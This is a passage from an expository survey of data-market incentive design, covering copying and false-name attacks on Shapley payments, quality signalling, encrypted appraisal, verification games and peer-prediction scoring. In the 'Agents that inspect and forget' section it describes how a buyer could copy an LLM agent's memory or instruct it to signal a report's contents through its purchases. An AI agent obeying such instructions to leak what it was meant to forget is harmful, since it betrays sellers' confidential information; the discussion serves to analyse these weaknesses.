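The factor c + 1 is there because an extra listing barely reduces the Shapley payment per listing in a large market. If 100 interchangeable datasets share the revenue equally and one seller adds a copy, that seller's share rises from 1/100 to 2/101, almost double. The penalty for one copy must therefore cut the payment per listing by at least half. Setting λ to log 2 cuts it by exactly half, so this is the mildest exponential penalty that works. With λ at 1, which Agarwal and colleagues use in an illustration, A and B would each get only about 18% of the revenue if they were honest.

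### Why some revenue must go unpaid

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that no rule can combine strict balance with protection against copying if sellers are anonymous. Three identical listings could come from three sellers or from two, one of whom has copied, and the market has no way to distinguish these cases. If there are three sellers, balance and symmetry entitle each to a third of the revenue. The market must therefore also pay a third per listing when two of the listings belong to A, which gives A two-thirds instead of the half it would earn without copying.

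The same reasoning shows how much revenue a payment rule must withhold to deter copying. If identical listings always earn the same amount, each extra listing must cut the pay per listing by at least half to keep a seller from gaining by adding a copy. A lone seller can then receive the full $12,000 and two sellers $6,000 each, but three can receive at most $3,000 each, and ten at most about $23 each. The loss under the similarity penalty is therefore avoidable with two identical sellers, but with ten, any anonymous rule that deters copying and pays identical listings equally must withhold at least 98% of the revenue.

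The Banzhaf payment reaches these maximum amounts when all the datasets are identical. It averages a seller's marginal contribution over all combinations of the other sellers instead of all orders. Han and colleagues prove that copying a dataset once does not change the seller's total Banzhaf payment. In their example, the seller earns 2 with either no copies or one, and their formula gives 1.5 with two copies.

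However, Banzhaf payments do not generally add up to what the buyer pays. Suppose any two of three datasets are enough for a perfect forecast, but one alone is useless. Each seller is due half of the revenue, so the market owes one and a half times what it collected. If the market scales the payments to match its revenue, copying can become profitable again, because three identical listings would each earn a third of the revenue.

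### Disguised copies and honest overlap

The guarantee for the similarity penalty covers only exact copies. Suppose A lists a reworked copy that is just as useful to buyers but has a measured similarity of zero to the other listings. A earns the full $4,000 for the copy and $2,000 for the original, for a total of $6,000, twice its honest pay. In this example, the disguise is profitable whenever the copy's similarity to the other two listings is below about 0.62. A seller could try this by paraphrasing text or generating synthetic records from real ones.

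The penalty also reduces the pay of honest sellers, as Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) object in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*. Ten honest sellers whose datasets all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another would keep only about 4% of their Shapley payments, even if each contributed something new. Some similarity measures also exaggerate overlap. Agarwal and colleagues give cosine similarity as an example of a measure, but it would score the records of two shops that each get about 1,000 visitors a day close to 1, even if their daily changes were unrelated.

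In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) group matching records, calculate a Shapley payment for each group, and divide that payment among the group's sellers. In a simulated market with eight sellers, a seller that both copied data and used extra names earned 1.74 times what it would have earned honestly under ordinary Shapley payments, but 0.96 times with grouping.

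This works only if the market chooses the right similarity cutoff, which varies with the kind of data. In a test on news texts, slightly altered copies typically had a similarity of 0.92 to the originals, so a cutoff of 0.95 was too strict to match them. In a test on images, altered copies were nearly identical to the originals, but the market needed a cutoff of about 0.9 to avoid merging different sellers' data.

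Grouping also leaves the market to decide how to divide the money within a group. In the $12,000 example, the three identical listings form one group that earns everything, and if each name gets an equal share, A collects $8,000 again. False matches can make cheating more profitable. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, when 40% of comparisons between unrelated data wrongly produced a match, a cheating seller earned 2.46 times its honest pay, more than with no defence. Grouping also does not stop sellers from exaggerating how useful their data is, the attack that *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses.

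### Splitting one dataset among several names

A seller can also gain without copying data, by splitting its dataset among several names. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. Suppose one record is worth $60 to a buyer, two are worth $80, three $90 and four $95, and two sellers have two records each. Each seller earns $47.50. If one of them registers its two records under separate names, its total rises to $53.33 and the other seller's pay falls to $41.67. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises a seller's expected pay whenever, as here, each extra record adds less value than the one before and these declines get smaller.

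They fix this by calculating a Shapley payment for every record and paying each seller the sum for its records. In the example, each record earns $23.75 no matter how the sellers package the records. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies versions of the four Shapley axioms and keeps a seller's pay independent of how others divide their data. The rule does not prevent copying, because it counts a copied record as a new one.

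Splitting can also pay when datasets are useful only in combination. In Burnat and Davidson's example, a buyer needs data from both A and B, so each earns half. If A divides its data into two parts and the buyer needs both, A earns two-thirds. The market cannot detect this by looking for similar data, because the parts have no records in common. In their simulation, splitting a dataset among three names raised a seller's pay by about 60%, whether or not the market grouped similar datasets using a strict cutoff. A looser cutoff raised the gain to 84%, because it merged the data of unrelated sellers.

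A market can make false names unprofitable by charging a fee for each name on every sale. In the $12,000 example, A's second name brings in an extra $2,000 and its third another $1,000, so a fee slightly above $2,000 would be enough. But honest sellers would have to pay the fee too. A one-time registration fee of the same size would not deter a seller whose data sells 100 times.

Identity checks avoid these fees, but they must establish who owns each account, since a firm can register real subsidiaries. Burnat and Davidson add that sellers lose some privacy when records show where their data came from.

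### Making every name pay for a model

Ohrimenko and colleagues achieve strict balance in a market where every participant both supplies data and pays for the improvement in its own model. A seller who registers a second name must therefore pay a second bill. The market divides the money in proportion to Shapley values, but it calculates those values from a measure that counts each participant's improvement as well as the accuracy of the shared model.

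Suppose two hospitals can each diagnose 50% of cases correctly with their own data and 100% with both datasets, and each pays $100 per percentage point gained. Each hospital pays $5,000 and receives $5,000 for its data. If one registers a copy of its data under a second name, it pays $5,000 under each name and receives $7,000 in total, so it loses $3,000 to the other hospital.

Ohrimenko and colleagues' proof that sellers never gain by copying their data assumes that copies leave the model unchanged, that more data never hurts, and that a dataset adds at least as much when other data is already present. The last assumption is the opposite of diminishing returns, under which Han and colleagues prove that copying never lowers a seller's Shapley payment. Ohrimenko and colleagues note that their assumption is sufficient but not necessary. In their test on images of handwritten digits, a participant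 with up to four copies received the same combined share as its honest counterpart.

This design excludes firms that want to sell data but have no use for a model. It may also have a loophole, because the proof assumes that a copy submits the same task as the original. A copy that submitted a task its own data could already solve would owe nothing and might still earn a share.

### Resale by buyers

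Buyers who receive the data itself can also copy it and sell it to others. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Data Trading via Profit Reallocation*, study chains in which each buyer can process the data and resell it to the next. Normally each seller keeps the whole price it receives and earns nothing from later sales. Ma and colleagues propose that the trading platform share the proceeds of each sale among the earlier sellers in the chain.

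Suppose a dataset is equally likely to be worth $900 or $2,000 to a broker, who can also resell it to a retailer for the same amount. The broker would pay up to $1,800 in the first case and $4,000 in the second. The original seller does best by charging $4,000 and selling half the time, which earns it $2,000 on average.

If the original seller also receives half of the resale price, the broker would pay only $1,350 or $3,000. Charging $1,350 now guarantees both sales and earns the seller an average of $2,075, including its share of the resale, compared with $2,000 from charging $3,000. The seller therefore lowers its price, and average welfare rises from $2,000 to $2,900.

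Ma and colleagues prove that sharing the proceeds never prevents a trade that would otherwise have happened. They assume that data is always worth more than it costs to process, and that its likely value to the next buyer rises in proportion to its value to the current one. In simulated chains of up to five sales, dividing the proceeds equally raised the number of trades by 120.0% and welfare by 50.4% on average. In one of the four settings, where processing could cost more than the data was worth, welfare rose by only about 12%.

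A platform can share only the proceeds of sales it knows about, so a broker can avoid sharing by reselling privately. False names are a threat here too, which Ma and colleagues leave to future work. If the platform divides proceeds equally, the original seller and the broker each receive half of what the retailer pays. But if the broker first sells the data to its own second account at a price of zero, the platform divides the retailer's payment among three names, and the broker collects two-thirds.

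## Proofs about quality disclosed before the sale: samples, trials and neutral tests

If payment depends on how much a dataset improves a model, somebody has to measure the improvement. The buyer risks a bad purchase if this happens only after delivery, but the seller risks giving the data away if it happens before the sale. A seller can try to avoid giving the data away by releasing only a few records or a test score.

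### Free samples

In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, a buyer wants to estimate an unknown number, such as a district's average daily foot traffic, and several sellers have readings of it. Some sellers' readings are precise and others' are noisy. The market works as follows:

1. Each seller commits to a number of free readings, up to a set maximum.
2. A buyer arrives, and each seller learns how precise its data is for that buyer and what it would cost to supply.
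3. The sellers hand over their free readings and report their costs.
4. The buyer judges each seller's precision by how widely its free readings vary, then runs the auction described earlier, which favours low variance and low cost.

Sellers choose the size of the sample before they know their own quality, so the size reveals nothing about it. Only the spread of the readings separates precise sellers from noisy ones, and a small sample separates them poorly. Let μ be the share of sellers whose data is precise, σ_L² and σ_H² the variances of precise and noisy data, and m the number of free readings. However close together the readings are, the buyer's estimate of the variance cannot fall below

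σ_L² + (σ_H² − σ_L²) / [1 + (μ / (1 − μ)) × (σ_H / σ_L)^(m − 1)].

If 60% of sellers have a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 4, the buyer starts with an estimate of 2.2. At best, two free readings can lower it to 1.75, and five to 1.12.

The paper proves that for any number of sellers, there are markets with a wide enough gap in quality in which no seller offers a sample and none would gain by being the first to do so. This is true even though a wider gap means a buyer needs fewer readings to tell precise sellers from the others.

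The reason is that a buyer who is unsure of the quality orders more data to compensate. Suppose 90% of sellers have a variance of 1 and 10% have a variance of 10,000, for an average of about 1,001. A buyer who would order 100 readings from a seller known to be precise orders about 3,160 from one whose precision is unknown. If two sellers have similar costs, each wins half the time and sells about 1,580 readings on average. If one of them gives away five readings, it wins whenever its data proves precise, but then sells only 100. It loses the sale when its data proves noisy. Its average falls to about 90 readings, and the higher profit on each one is far too small to make up the difference.

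Competition can reverse this. If four rivals each give five free readings, a seller who gives none wins only if all four turn out to be noisy, which happens once in 10,000 sales. The paper proves that with enough sellers, the only equilibrium is for every seller to give the maximum number of free readings. Giving even one fewer puts a seller at a disadvantage, because some rival is likely to look slightly more precise at an equally low cost.

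The paper also simulates markets of two to ten sellers, each of whom can give away at most five readings. With ten sellers, full disclosure was the only equilibrium at every quality gap tested. Sellers in smaller markets sometimes settled on giving two readings. With five sellers, when the standard deviation of noisy data was 140 to 250 times that of precise data, giving no readings and giving two were both stable, so the outcome depended on what sellers expected of each other.

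A sample of this kind measures noise but not bias. A sensor that misses every second visitor may give very consistent readings that are all wrong. The proofs also assume that sellers don't choose which readings to give away. A seller who could pick the five most similar readings out of 10,000 would make the data look precise, whatever the quality of the rest.

### Training a model on part of the data

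A few free records give a buyer little evidence of how well a model will perform after training on the whole dataset. In *Selling Data To a Machine Learner*, Chen, Li and Xu (2022) therefore study a larger trial. They assume that neither side knows the quality of the data at first, since the seller has not seen the buyer's model and the buyer has not seen the records. The seller releases part of the dataset, the buyer trains its model on that part, and both see the resulting accuracy. The seller then sets a price for the rest.

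The buyer keeps the data the seller has already released, so it will pay only for the improvement it expects from the remaining data. Both sides learn more about quality from a larger trial, but it leaves the seller with less to sell.

Suppose a dataset is equally likely to produce an excellent model or an ordinary one. Half of the buyers are demanding and would pay $100,000 for an excellent model and $20,000 for an ordinary one. The others would pay $20,000 for either. The seller cannot tell the two kinds of buyer apart. Without a trial, the data is worth $60,000 on average to a demanding buyer, and the seller earns the most on average by charging that price and selling only to demanding buyers.

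| Data released | How often the trial identifies the quality | Value of the trial model | Price after a good result | Price after a bad result | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trial | None | $60,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 1% | 70% | None | $76,000 | $44,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | 90% | None | $92,000 | $20,000 | $33,000 |
| 20% | 100% | $20,000 if the data is good | $80,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

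Releasing 1% of the data changes the price but not who buys, because the seller still earns the most by selling only to demanding buyers. By releasing 5%, the seller learns when to cut the price and sell to everybody. Releasing 20% is more informative, but if the data is good, it also gives the less demanding buyers everything they need for free.

Chen and colleagues prove that a trial never raises revenue if each buyer's value is a personal factor multiplied by the same function of accuracy. For example, one kind of buyer might always value a model at twice what the other kind does. The seller would then want to sell to the same buyers whatever the trial showed. The price would rise after good results and fall after bad ones, but the average price would stay the same, and the seller would have given some data away. The proof covers buyers who pay a constant amount per point of accuracy,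 as in the marketplace of Agarwal and colleagues.

Trials are more promising when a weak model is nearly worthless but a strong one is valuable, as might be the case in medical diagnosis. Even then, it can be hard for the seller to choose what to release. Chen and colleagues prove that if the data consists of features, such as patients' ages and medications, and the seller can release only a limited number of them, it is computationally hard to guarantee even about 73% of the best possible revenue. Selling all the data without a trial guarantees at least half of the best revenue if there are two kinds of buyer, and at least a third if there are three.

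### Why a buyer may want a bad result

Chen and colleagues point out that the seller can work out the model's accuracy from its predictions on test data, which is usually public. This keeps the buyer from lying about the score, but the buyer still trains the model and could do it badly on purpose. In the 5% trial, a demanding buyer pays $92,000 for the rest of the data if the result is good. If it spoils the training, it can pay $20,000 instead and train the model properly later.

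If every buyer is expected to do this, the seller learns nothing from a bad result. It goes back to charging $60,000 and has given away 5% of the data for no benefit.

Payment by results has the same weakness. If nobody can check the results a buyer reports after receiving the data, the buyer will report whatever makes the payment lowest. A pricing rule that gives buyers no reason to lie must therefore charge a flat price, whatever they report.

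Even if somebody else measures the results, the buyer can cut its bill by corrupting its test records. In a yes-or-no task, for example, the buyer could replace the correct answers for half of the test records with coin flips. Any model will be right about half the time on those records, so an improvement from 70% to 90% accuracy will look like an improvement from 60% to 70%. The buyer can do this without knowing anything about the seller's data.

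### Neutral tests and encrypted scores

If the marketplace operator runs the test, as Agarwal and colleagues propose, the buyer cannot spoil the training or misstate the score, but both sides must trust the operator with their data. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, Hannun and Van Der Maaten, 2022) proposes using secure multi-party computation to appraise data before a model owner buys it. This technique lets several parties calculate a result together while keeping their inputs secret.

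*Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach further. Each party splits every number it holds into random pieces that add up to the original, so 17 might become 1,005 and −988. A single piece reveals nothing. The parties calculate with the pieces and combine only the results at the end, so they learn the score and nothing else.

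A seller might try to raise the score by altering the pieces it holds. To catch this, the parties also hold pieces of a second number for each value v, equal to α × v, where α is a multiplier that none of them knows. If the seller adds ε to v, the second number is off by α × ε.

The seller could also run the test on a better dataset than the one it plans to deliver. Peng and colleagues therefore require the seller to publish a hash of the dataset beforehand, which is a short code calculated from the records. It is practically impossible to find another dataset with the same hash. The encrypted calculation recomputes the hash and stops if it doesn't match the published one.

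Checking the whole dataset is slow. In one test, which counted how many of a buyer's customers appeared in a combined dataset of 65,536 records, the full procedure took about 44 minutes. Checking only randomly chosen blocks of data cut this to about 2.4 minutes. A check of c random blocks misses every altered block with probability (1 − a)^c, where a is the share of blocks the seller altered. The buyer needs to check about 458 blocks to have a 99% chance of catching a seller who altered 1% of them, however large the dataset is.

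A matching hash shows that the seller tested the dataset it had promised, but the records may still be false. The score can also reveal data. If it counts the customers that two firms have in common, a buyer who submits a single name learns whether that person is in the seller's records. Encryption cannot prevent this, so the seller has to limit which tests buyers can run and how often.

Encryption does not stop a buyer from using false test data either. Peng and colleagues assume that buyers want an accurate score and leave false test data to future work. They argue that a buyer would find it hard to manipulate the score precisely without seeing the seller's data, and that too low a score could push the price below the seller's reservation price and end the sale. The risk of losing the sale does deter manipulation, but controlling the score is easier than they suggest. A buyer who replaces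 half of the test answers with coin flips halves the measured gain on average, whatever the seller's data contains.

A public test set would remove the opportunity to cheat, but it might not represent the buyer's own problem well. Requiring buyers to publish a hash of their test data in advance, as sellers do, would stop them from changing it later but not from submitting false data. Peng and colleagues also consider this requirement impractical for buyers who use the market only occasionally.

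### Setting the price before or after the test

A buyer gains from a bad score only if the price depends on it, so the seller could remove that incentive by fixing the price first and then letting the buyer test the data before deciding whether to buy. Peng and colleagues compare setting the price before the test with setting it after, and find that the buyer and the seller benefit from different orders.

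If the test comes before the seller sets the price, the seller can charge more when the data is better than expected. When the data is worse than expected, the seller lowers the price, and under their assumptions about how buyers' values are distributed, this leaves the buyer better off than without a test. If the price is already fixed, the test can only help the buyer, who can now refuse a bad purchase.

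An example shows how large these effects can be and what happens when the seller anticipates the test. Suppose a dataset is equally likely to add 20 points of accuracy or five. The buyer values each point at an amount that is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1,000, and the seller does not know that amount. Without a test, the seller's most profitable price is $6,250, which the buyer accepts if they value each point at $500 or more.

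| Arrangement | Price if the data is good | Price if the data is poor | Seller's average revenue | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $6,250 | $6,250 | $3,125 | $1,563 |
| Test, then price | $10,000 | $2,500 | $3,125 | $1,563 |
| Price of $6,250, then an unexpected test | $6,250 | $6,250 | $2,148 | $2,363 |
| Price set in expectation of a test | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $1,250 |

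Testing before pricing leaves both averages unchanged here, because every buyer's value is proportional to the gain in accuracy. But it protects buyers from overpaying. Without a test, anyone who buys the poor data at $6,250 loses at least $1,250, and that risk may keep a cautious firm out of the market.

An unexpected test after pricing helps the buyer at the seller's expense. Peng and colleagues' result for this order takes the price as given, but a seller that knows the buyer will test the data no longer expects to sell poor data at a high price, so it charges $10,000 and sells only when the data is good. Both sides then do worse than with no test, because poor data that some buyers would gladly have bought for $2,500 goes unsold.

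If the seller sets the price after the test, based on the result, a buyer can save $7,500 by making good data look poor. Setting the price before the test removes this incentive, but then the price cannot depend on the measured quality.

### Paying to verify before paying the price

When the price is set before delivery, the seller may be tempted to deliver something worse than it advertised. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a market for trained models. The buyer orders a model at a published price and can test the delivered model on its own data before paying. Testing costs money, and a buyer who rejects the model pays the seller nothing and cannot use it.

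Suppose a good model is worth $100,000 to the buyer and a poor one $20,000. The buyer orders the good model for $60,000. To supply it, the seller must pay $15,000 in compensation to the people whose data it used, compared with $5,000 for the poor model. A perfectly accurate test costs the buyer $4,000.

If the buyer always tested, the seller would always deliver the good model, and the tests would be a waste of money. But if the buyer never tested, the seller would always deliver the poor one. In equilibrium, the seller therefore cheats some of the time and the buyer tests some of the time. The seller cheats just often enough for a test to be worth its cost:

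chance of cheating = cost of the test / (price − value of the poor model) = $4,000 / $40,000 = 10%.

The buyer tests just often enough to wipe out the seller's gain from cheating:

chance of testing = saving from cheating / (price − cost of the poor model) = $10,000 / $55,000 ≈ 18%.

If the test cost half as much, the seller would cheat half as often, but the buyer would test just as often. The buyer gains $32,000 on average, compared with $40,000 from a seller it could trust completely.

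A real test can reject a good model or accept a poor one. If the good model is right 90% of the time and the poor one 70%, a buyer with 50 test cases might accept any model that gets at least 40 right. This rule accepts 99% of good models and 8% of poor ones. At the same cost per test, the seller then cheats about 12% of the time and the buyer tests about 20% of the time.

If a test costs more than the $40,000 a buyer could lose by accepting the poor model, the buyer never tests and the seller always cheats. Even a cheap test won't deter cheating if it is so inaccurate that the seller profits from cheating despite the risk of rejection.

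Li and colleagues also show how a low price can encourage cheating. In their example, a good model is worth $1,000 to the buyer and costs $10, a poor one is worth $11 and costs $9, and a test costs a hundredth of a cent. If the buyer orders the good model and the seller delivers the poor one, the buyer is still $1 better off accepting it. The threat to test and reject is therefore not credible, so the seller always cheats, and the buyer does best by ordering the poor model for $9. A higher price for the good model could make both sides better off, because the buyer would then have a reason to reject a poor one.

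A buyer in this market can only accept or reject the model, so it cannot lower the price by misreporting a score. It might still reject a good model hoping to negotiate a discount, but the analysis covers only a single sale without further bargaining. Raw data poses a bigger problem, because buyers who test the data on their own computers can reject it and keep a copy. To prevent this, the test would have to run on a marketplace's computers or under encryption.

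| Arrangement | Dishonesty it prevents | What it assumes about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trial training | False claims about the score, if the seller sees the predictions | The buyer trains its model properly, and the test data is genuine |
| Test by the marketplace | False scores and deliberately bad training | The buyer submits its real task, and both sides trust the operator |
| Encrypted test | False scores and swapped datasets | The buyer submits genuine test data |
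| Paid verification | Some deliveries of inferior models | The buyer has enough representative test cases and cannot use what it rejects |

### Agents that inspect and forget

A software agent could read a report before the sale and then forget it, which a person cannot do. In an earlier proposal called the Information Bazaar, a buyer sends an agent based on a large language model to read what sellers are offering. The agent decides what is worth buying and passes on only that. It can therefore judge the full contents without sellers giving away the information it rejects.

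*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that reading an offer does not reveal what the seller has left out. In its example, a forecaster puts the chance of an event at 10%. The seller knows one fact that would raise this to 40% and a second that would then lower it to 20%. The event might be a supplier's bankruptcy, with a missed loan payment as the first fact and a new investor as the second.

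If the seller's reward depends on how valuable the information looks to the agent, the seller earns more by withholding the second fact. Under the scoring rule in the example, the first fact alone appears to be worth ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39, while the two facts together are worth ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69.

Their remedy is to let the agent go back to the market for information about the offers it is considering. Somebody else can earn money by selling the agent the missing fact. Another agent can check the offer of that fact in the same way, up to a fixed number of levels.

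The agents must keep the information they buy along the way. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with a buyer choosing between legumes and rice. One seller warns that raw legumes are toxic, another warns that rice is unhealthy, and a third explains that boiling removes the toxins from legumes. If the agent uses the third fact only to choose between the two warnings and then discards it, the buyer will settle for rice.

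Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, when the agent keeps its purchases, a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well under this procedure as under any other that relies only on purchased information. The buyer may still find afterwards that it could have spent less by buying only the fact that settled the matter. They have built a working server that runs the procedure.

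The guarantee depends on the proof's assumption that the agent forgets what it doesn't buy. A buyer who controls the agent's memory can save a copy. Even without that control, the buyer can learn what the agent has read from what it chooses to buy. For example, a buyer could tell its agent to buy a certain $1 item whenever an expensive report contains bad news, and so learn the report's main point for $1. To prevent both problems, someone other than the buyer would have to control the agent's memory and the instructions it accepts.

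Correcting a misleading claim can also cost too much. In a related scheme that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose for training AI systems, a participant may know a fact that points to the right decision but expect a second, cheap fact to wrongly cast doubt on it. If the evidence that would answer the doubt costs more than the decision is worth, the participant does not offer the first fact.

An agent can spot missing columns or obvious errors in training data by reading the records, but it would usually have to train the buyer's model on the data to find out how much the model would improve.

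## Proofs about quality checked after delivery: audits and comparison with other sellers

A buyer can test data after delivery instead of before the sale, and let the payment depend on the quality it finds. Sometimes the buyer can judge a seller's records on their own. When it can't, it may be able to compare them with what other sellers delivered.

### An auction for units of information

In the auction from *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, the buyer wants to estimate one number, such as average spending per customer. Each seller states a price per record and the variance of its records. The seller with the lowest product of price and variance wins. That product is the price per unit of precision, where precision is the inverse of variance.

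Suppose seller A asks $2 per record and its records have a variance of 4, while seller B asks $3 and has a variance of 2. A scores 8 and B scores 6, so B wins even though its records cost more.

The winner receives the runner-up's price per unit of precision. If s is the runner-up's score and V is the winner's reported variance, the winner gets s / V per record, which is $4 for B. The buyer then picks the number of records n that minimises

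β × V / n + (payment per record) × n.

Here V / n is the variance of the buyer's estimate, and β is how much each unit of that variance costs the buyer. The best choice is n = V × √(β / s). If β is $80,000, the buyer takes 200 records from B.

This payment keeps sellers honest about their costs only if the buyer knows how good each seller's data is. If the buyer doesn't know, seller A can claim a variance of 2, which lowers its score to 4. The table shows what happens if nobody checks.

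| | Honest reports | A claims a variance of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | B | A |
| Payment per record | $4 | $3 |
| Records bought | 200 | 231 |
| Total payment | $800 | $693 |
| Winner's profit | $200 | $231 |
| Variance of the buyer's estimate | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Buyer's total cost, including error | $1,600 | $2,078 |

A would earn even more from a bigger lie. The total payment is √(β × s), which does not depend on the winner's claim, so claiming a lower variance only reduces the number of records the winner must deliver. If A claimed a variance of 1, it would deliver about 115 records for the same $693 and keep $462.

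### Checking the winner's claim

The auction therefore adds a check after delivery, in which the buyer estimates the variance from the records. If the estimate is higher than the winning seller claimed, the buyer cancels the contract and pays nothing, while the seller still bears the cost of supplying the data.

If the check were perfect, A's lie would cost it $462. Claiming too high a variance would not help either, because the seller would have to deliver more records for the same money. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* proves that, with a perfect check, a seller would do best to be honest about both price and variance, whatever the other sellers did.

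A real check is noisy. The variance of 200 records exceeds the true value about half the time, so a strict check would reject about half of all honest deliveries. B spends $600 to earn $800, so it must pass at least 75% of the time to break even. Under a strict check, an honest B would lose money on average and do better to stay out.

The buyer can allow a margin of error, but too wide a margin encourages exaggeration again. The table shows B's best claim under three rules, assuming B's readings are normally distributed.

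| The buyer cancels if the measured variance is | B's average profit if honest | B's most profitable claim (true variance: 2) | B's average profit with that claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the claim | −$190 | 2.35 | $68 |
| More than 20% above the claim | $178 | 2.00 | $178 |
| More than 30% above the claim | $198 | 1.86 | $220 |

With the widest margin, B gains $22 by understating its variance by 7%. Lies of this size can pass the check because they can't be reliably distinguished from chance. A's claim of 2 when the truth is 4 would almost never pass, even with a 30% margin.

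The paper's simulations show a similar pattern. In one, ten sellers offer images labelled by people, and each reports how many independent labels it has per image. A seller could inflate that number by reusing one person's labels. With no check, the seller under study did best by exaggerating as much as possible. A check that allowed for error brought its best claim close to the truth, and a stricter check led it to understate the number.

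### How close the auction comes to honesty

The main theorem is that a seller who reports a variance slightly above the true one and a price slightly above its cost can gain little by reporting anything else, whatever the other sellers report. The higher variance makes a wrongful rejection less likely, and the higher price compensates for the remaining risk. If an honest delivery still failed 3% of the time, a seller with a cost of $3 would ask for about $3.09.

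Both the distortions and the possible gain shrink roughly in proportion to √(log n / n) when the error of the variance estimate behaves as it does for normal data. Ignoring constants, this expression is about 16% for 200 records and 2% for 20,000, so the guarantee is useful for large purchases but weak for small ones.

The buyer still pays extra because competition is imperfect. If the buyer knew B's cost and variance, it could pay $3 per record, for a total cost of about $1,386. The auction raises this by 15%, to $1,600, because B receives A's price per unit of precision. Noise in the check adds a further loss, which disappears as the purchase grows.

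The theorem assumes that a seller cannot alter its records to pass the check. Seller A could move every reading closer to the average of its readings until the variance fell from 4 to 2. The records would then pass, but the average would stay the same, so the buyer's estimate would be no more accurate. Like the free samples described earlier, the check measures noise but not bias.

In the paper's main analysis, a buyer that cancels the contract can keep the data. A dishonest buyer could therefore reject good records and keep them, as with tests of raw data before payment. To prevent this, a neutral party would have to run the check or at least be able to repeat it.

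The auction also assumes that the winner can supply as many records as the buyer wants. This suits a seller who can produce more data, but a firm with an existing file of 150 records could not fill B's order. Buying from several sellers would solve this and also protect the buyer from one seller's bias, but the paper leaves that design to future work.

### Paying for data that predicts other data

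A buyer who cannot judge a dataset on its own can use *peer prediction*, which pays for each report according to how well it fits other people's reports. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) traces the method to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who introduced it in 2005 for cases where nobody can check the truth. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) applies it to whole datasets. Markets that pay for newly collected data also compare sellers with one another, but they use different formulas.

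Each seller's score is

log [P(other sellers' data, given this seller's data) / P(other sellers' data)].

Statisticians call this quantity *pointwise mutual information*. It is positive if the seller's data made the other data look more likely, and negative if less likely.

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a drug works for 80% of patients or for 20%, and considers the two equally likely. A clinic and a hospital each have the record of one patient. Before seeing any data, the buyer puts the chance that the hospital's record shows a success at 50%. If the clinic reports a success, the chance that the drug works for 80% of patients rises to 80%, and the chance of a success at the hospital rises to

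0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

If the hospital also reports a success, the clinic scores log(0.68 / 0.5), or about 0.31. If the hospital reports a failure, the clinic scores log(0.32 / 0.5), or about −0.45.

To avoid charging sellers, Chen and colleagues add a constant to the score and rescale it to fit the budget. Suppose each seller gets $800 plus $1,000 times its score. The table shows what a clinic with one success can expect if the hospital is honest.

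| The clinic submits | Payment if the hospital has a success (68%) | Payment if the hospital has a failure (32%) | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its success | $1,107 | $354 | $866 |
| Its success, listed twice | $1,225 | $46 | $848 |
| Nothing | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| A failure | $354 | $1,107 | $595 |

Copying the record raises the payment when the hospital agrees but lowers it by more when the hospital doesn't. The copy makes the clinic's data look more conclusive than it is, so the clinic is scored as overconfident.

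### Why honest data earns the most on average

The proof compares two sets of probabilities for the other sellers' data. Let p(t) be the probability that a seller with data d should give to the others having data t, and let q(t) be the probability that follows from a false report d′. The part of the score that does not depend on the seller's report cancels out, so on average honesty earns more than the lie by

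Σ p(t) × log [p(t) / q(t)],

summed over all possible t. This sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. For a clinic that reports a failure instead of a success, it is 0.68 × log(0.68 / 0.32) + 0.32 × log(0.32 / 0.68), or about 0.271. This matches the $271 difference in the table.

This is the weaker kind of truthfulness, because the clinic calculates its probabilities assuming that the hospital is honest. It also doesn't rule out lies that cost the seller nothing. If the clinic adds an invented success and an invented failure, the two cancel out in the buyer's estimate, and the clinic's average payment stays at $866. This doesn't harm a buyer who only wants the drug's success rate, but the records still contain two invented patients if the buyer later uses them for something else.

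Chen and colleagues call a payment rule *sensitive* if a seller always loses by submitting data that changes the buyer's estimate. When the unknown quantity has a limited number of possible values and each value leads to different data, it is enough for the other sellers to have, between them, one fewer record than there are possible values. For example, one record is enough if there are two possible success rates, and 100 are enough if there are 101.

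The payments do not account for what it costs a seller to share. A clinic with a reservation price of $900 would refuse an average payment of $866, and the buyer cannot learn that reservation price from the score. Chen and colleagues treat participation as voluntary if payments are never negative, which is enough only for a seller who can share at no cost. They also do not guarantee that more accurate data earns more.

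### Scoring against the buyer's own records

If the buyer has reliable test data, it can use that instead of the other sellers' data. *Truthful Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Zheng, Qi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same score then makes honesty a seller's best strategy on average, whatever other sellers do, because the score doesn't use their reports.

The mutual-information score differs from ordinary test accuracy, which can reward a seller for tampering with its data. In one example, 90% of a seller's records belong to one category, while the test set is evenly split. The seller can expect higher test accuracy if it deletes some records from that category. In simulations, copying some of the data raised average test accuracy from 80% to 85% but lowered the score from 2.45 to 2.42. Deleting records left accuracy unchanged at 86% and lowered the score from 2.14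 to 1.78.

Zheng and colleagues also found an easier way to calculate the score. Earlier formulas required a sum or integral over every possible value of the unknown quantity. Theirs needs only one value, η, which the buyer can choose freely:

score = log [P(η given the seller's data) × P(η given the test data) / (P(η) × P(η given both))].

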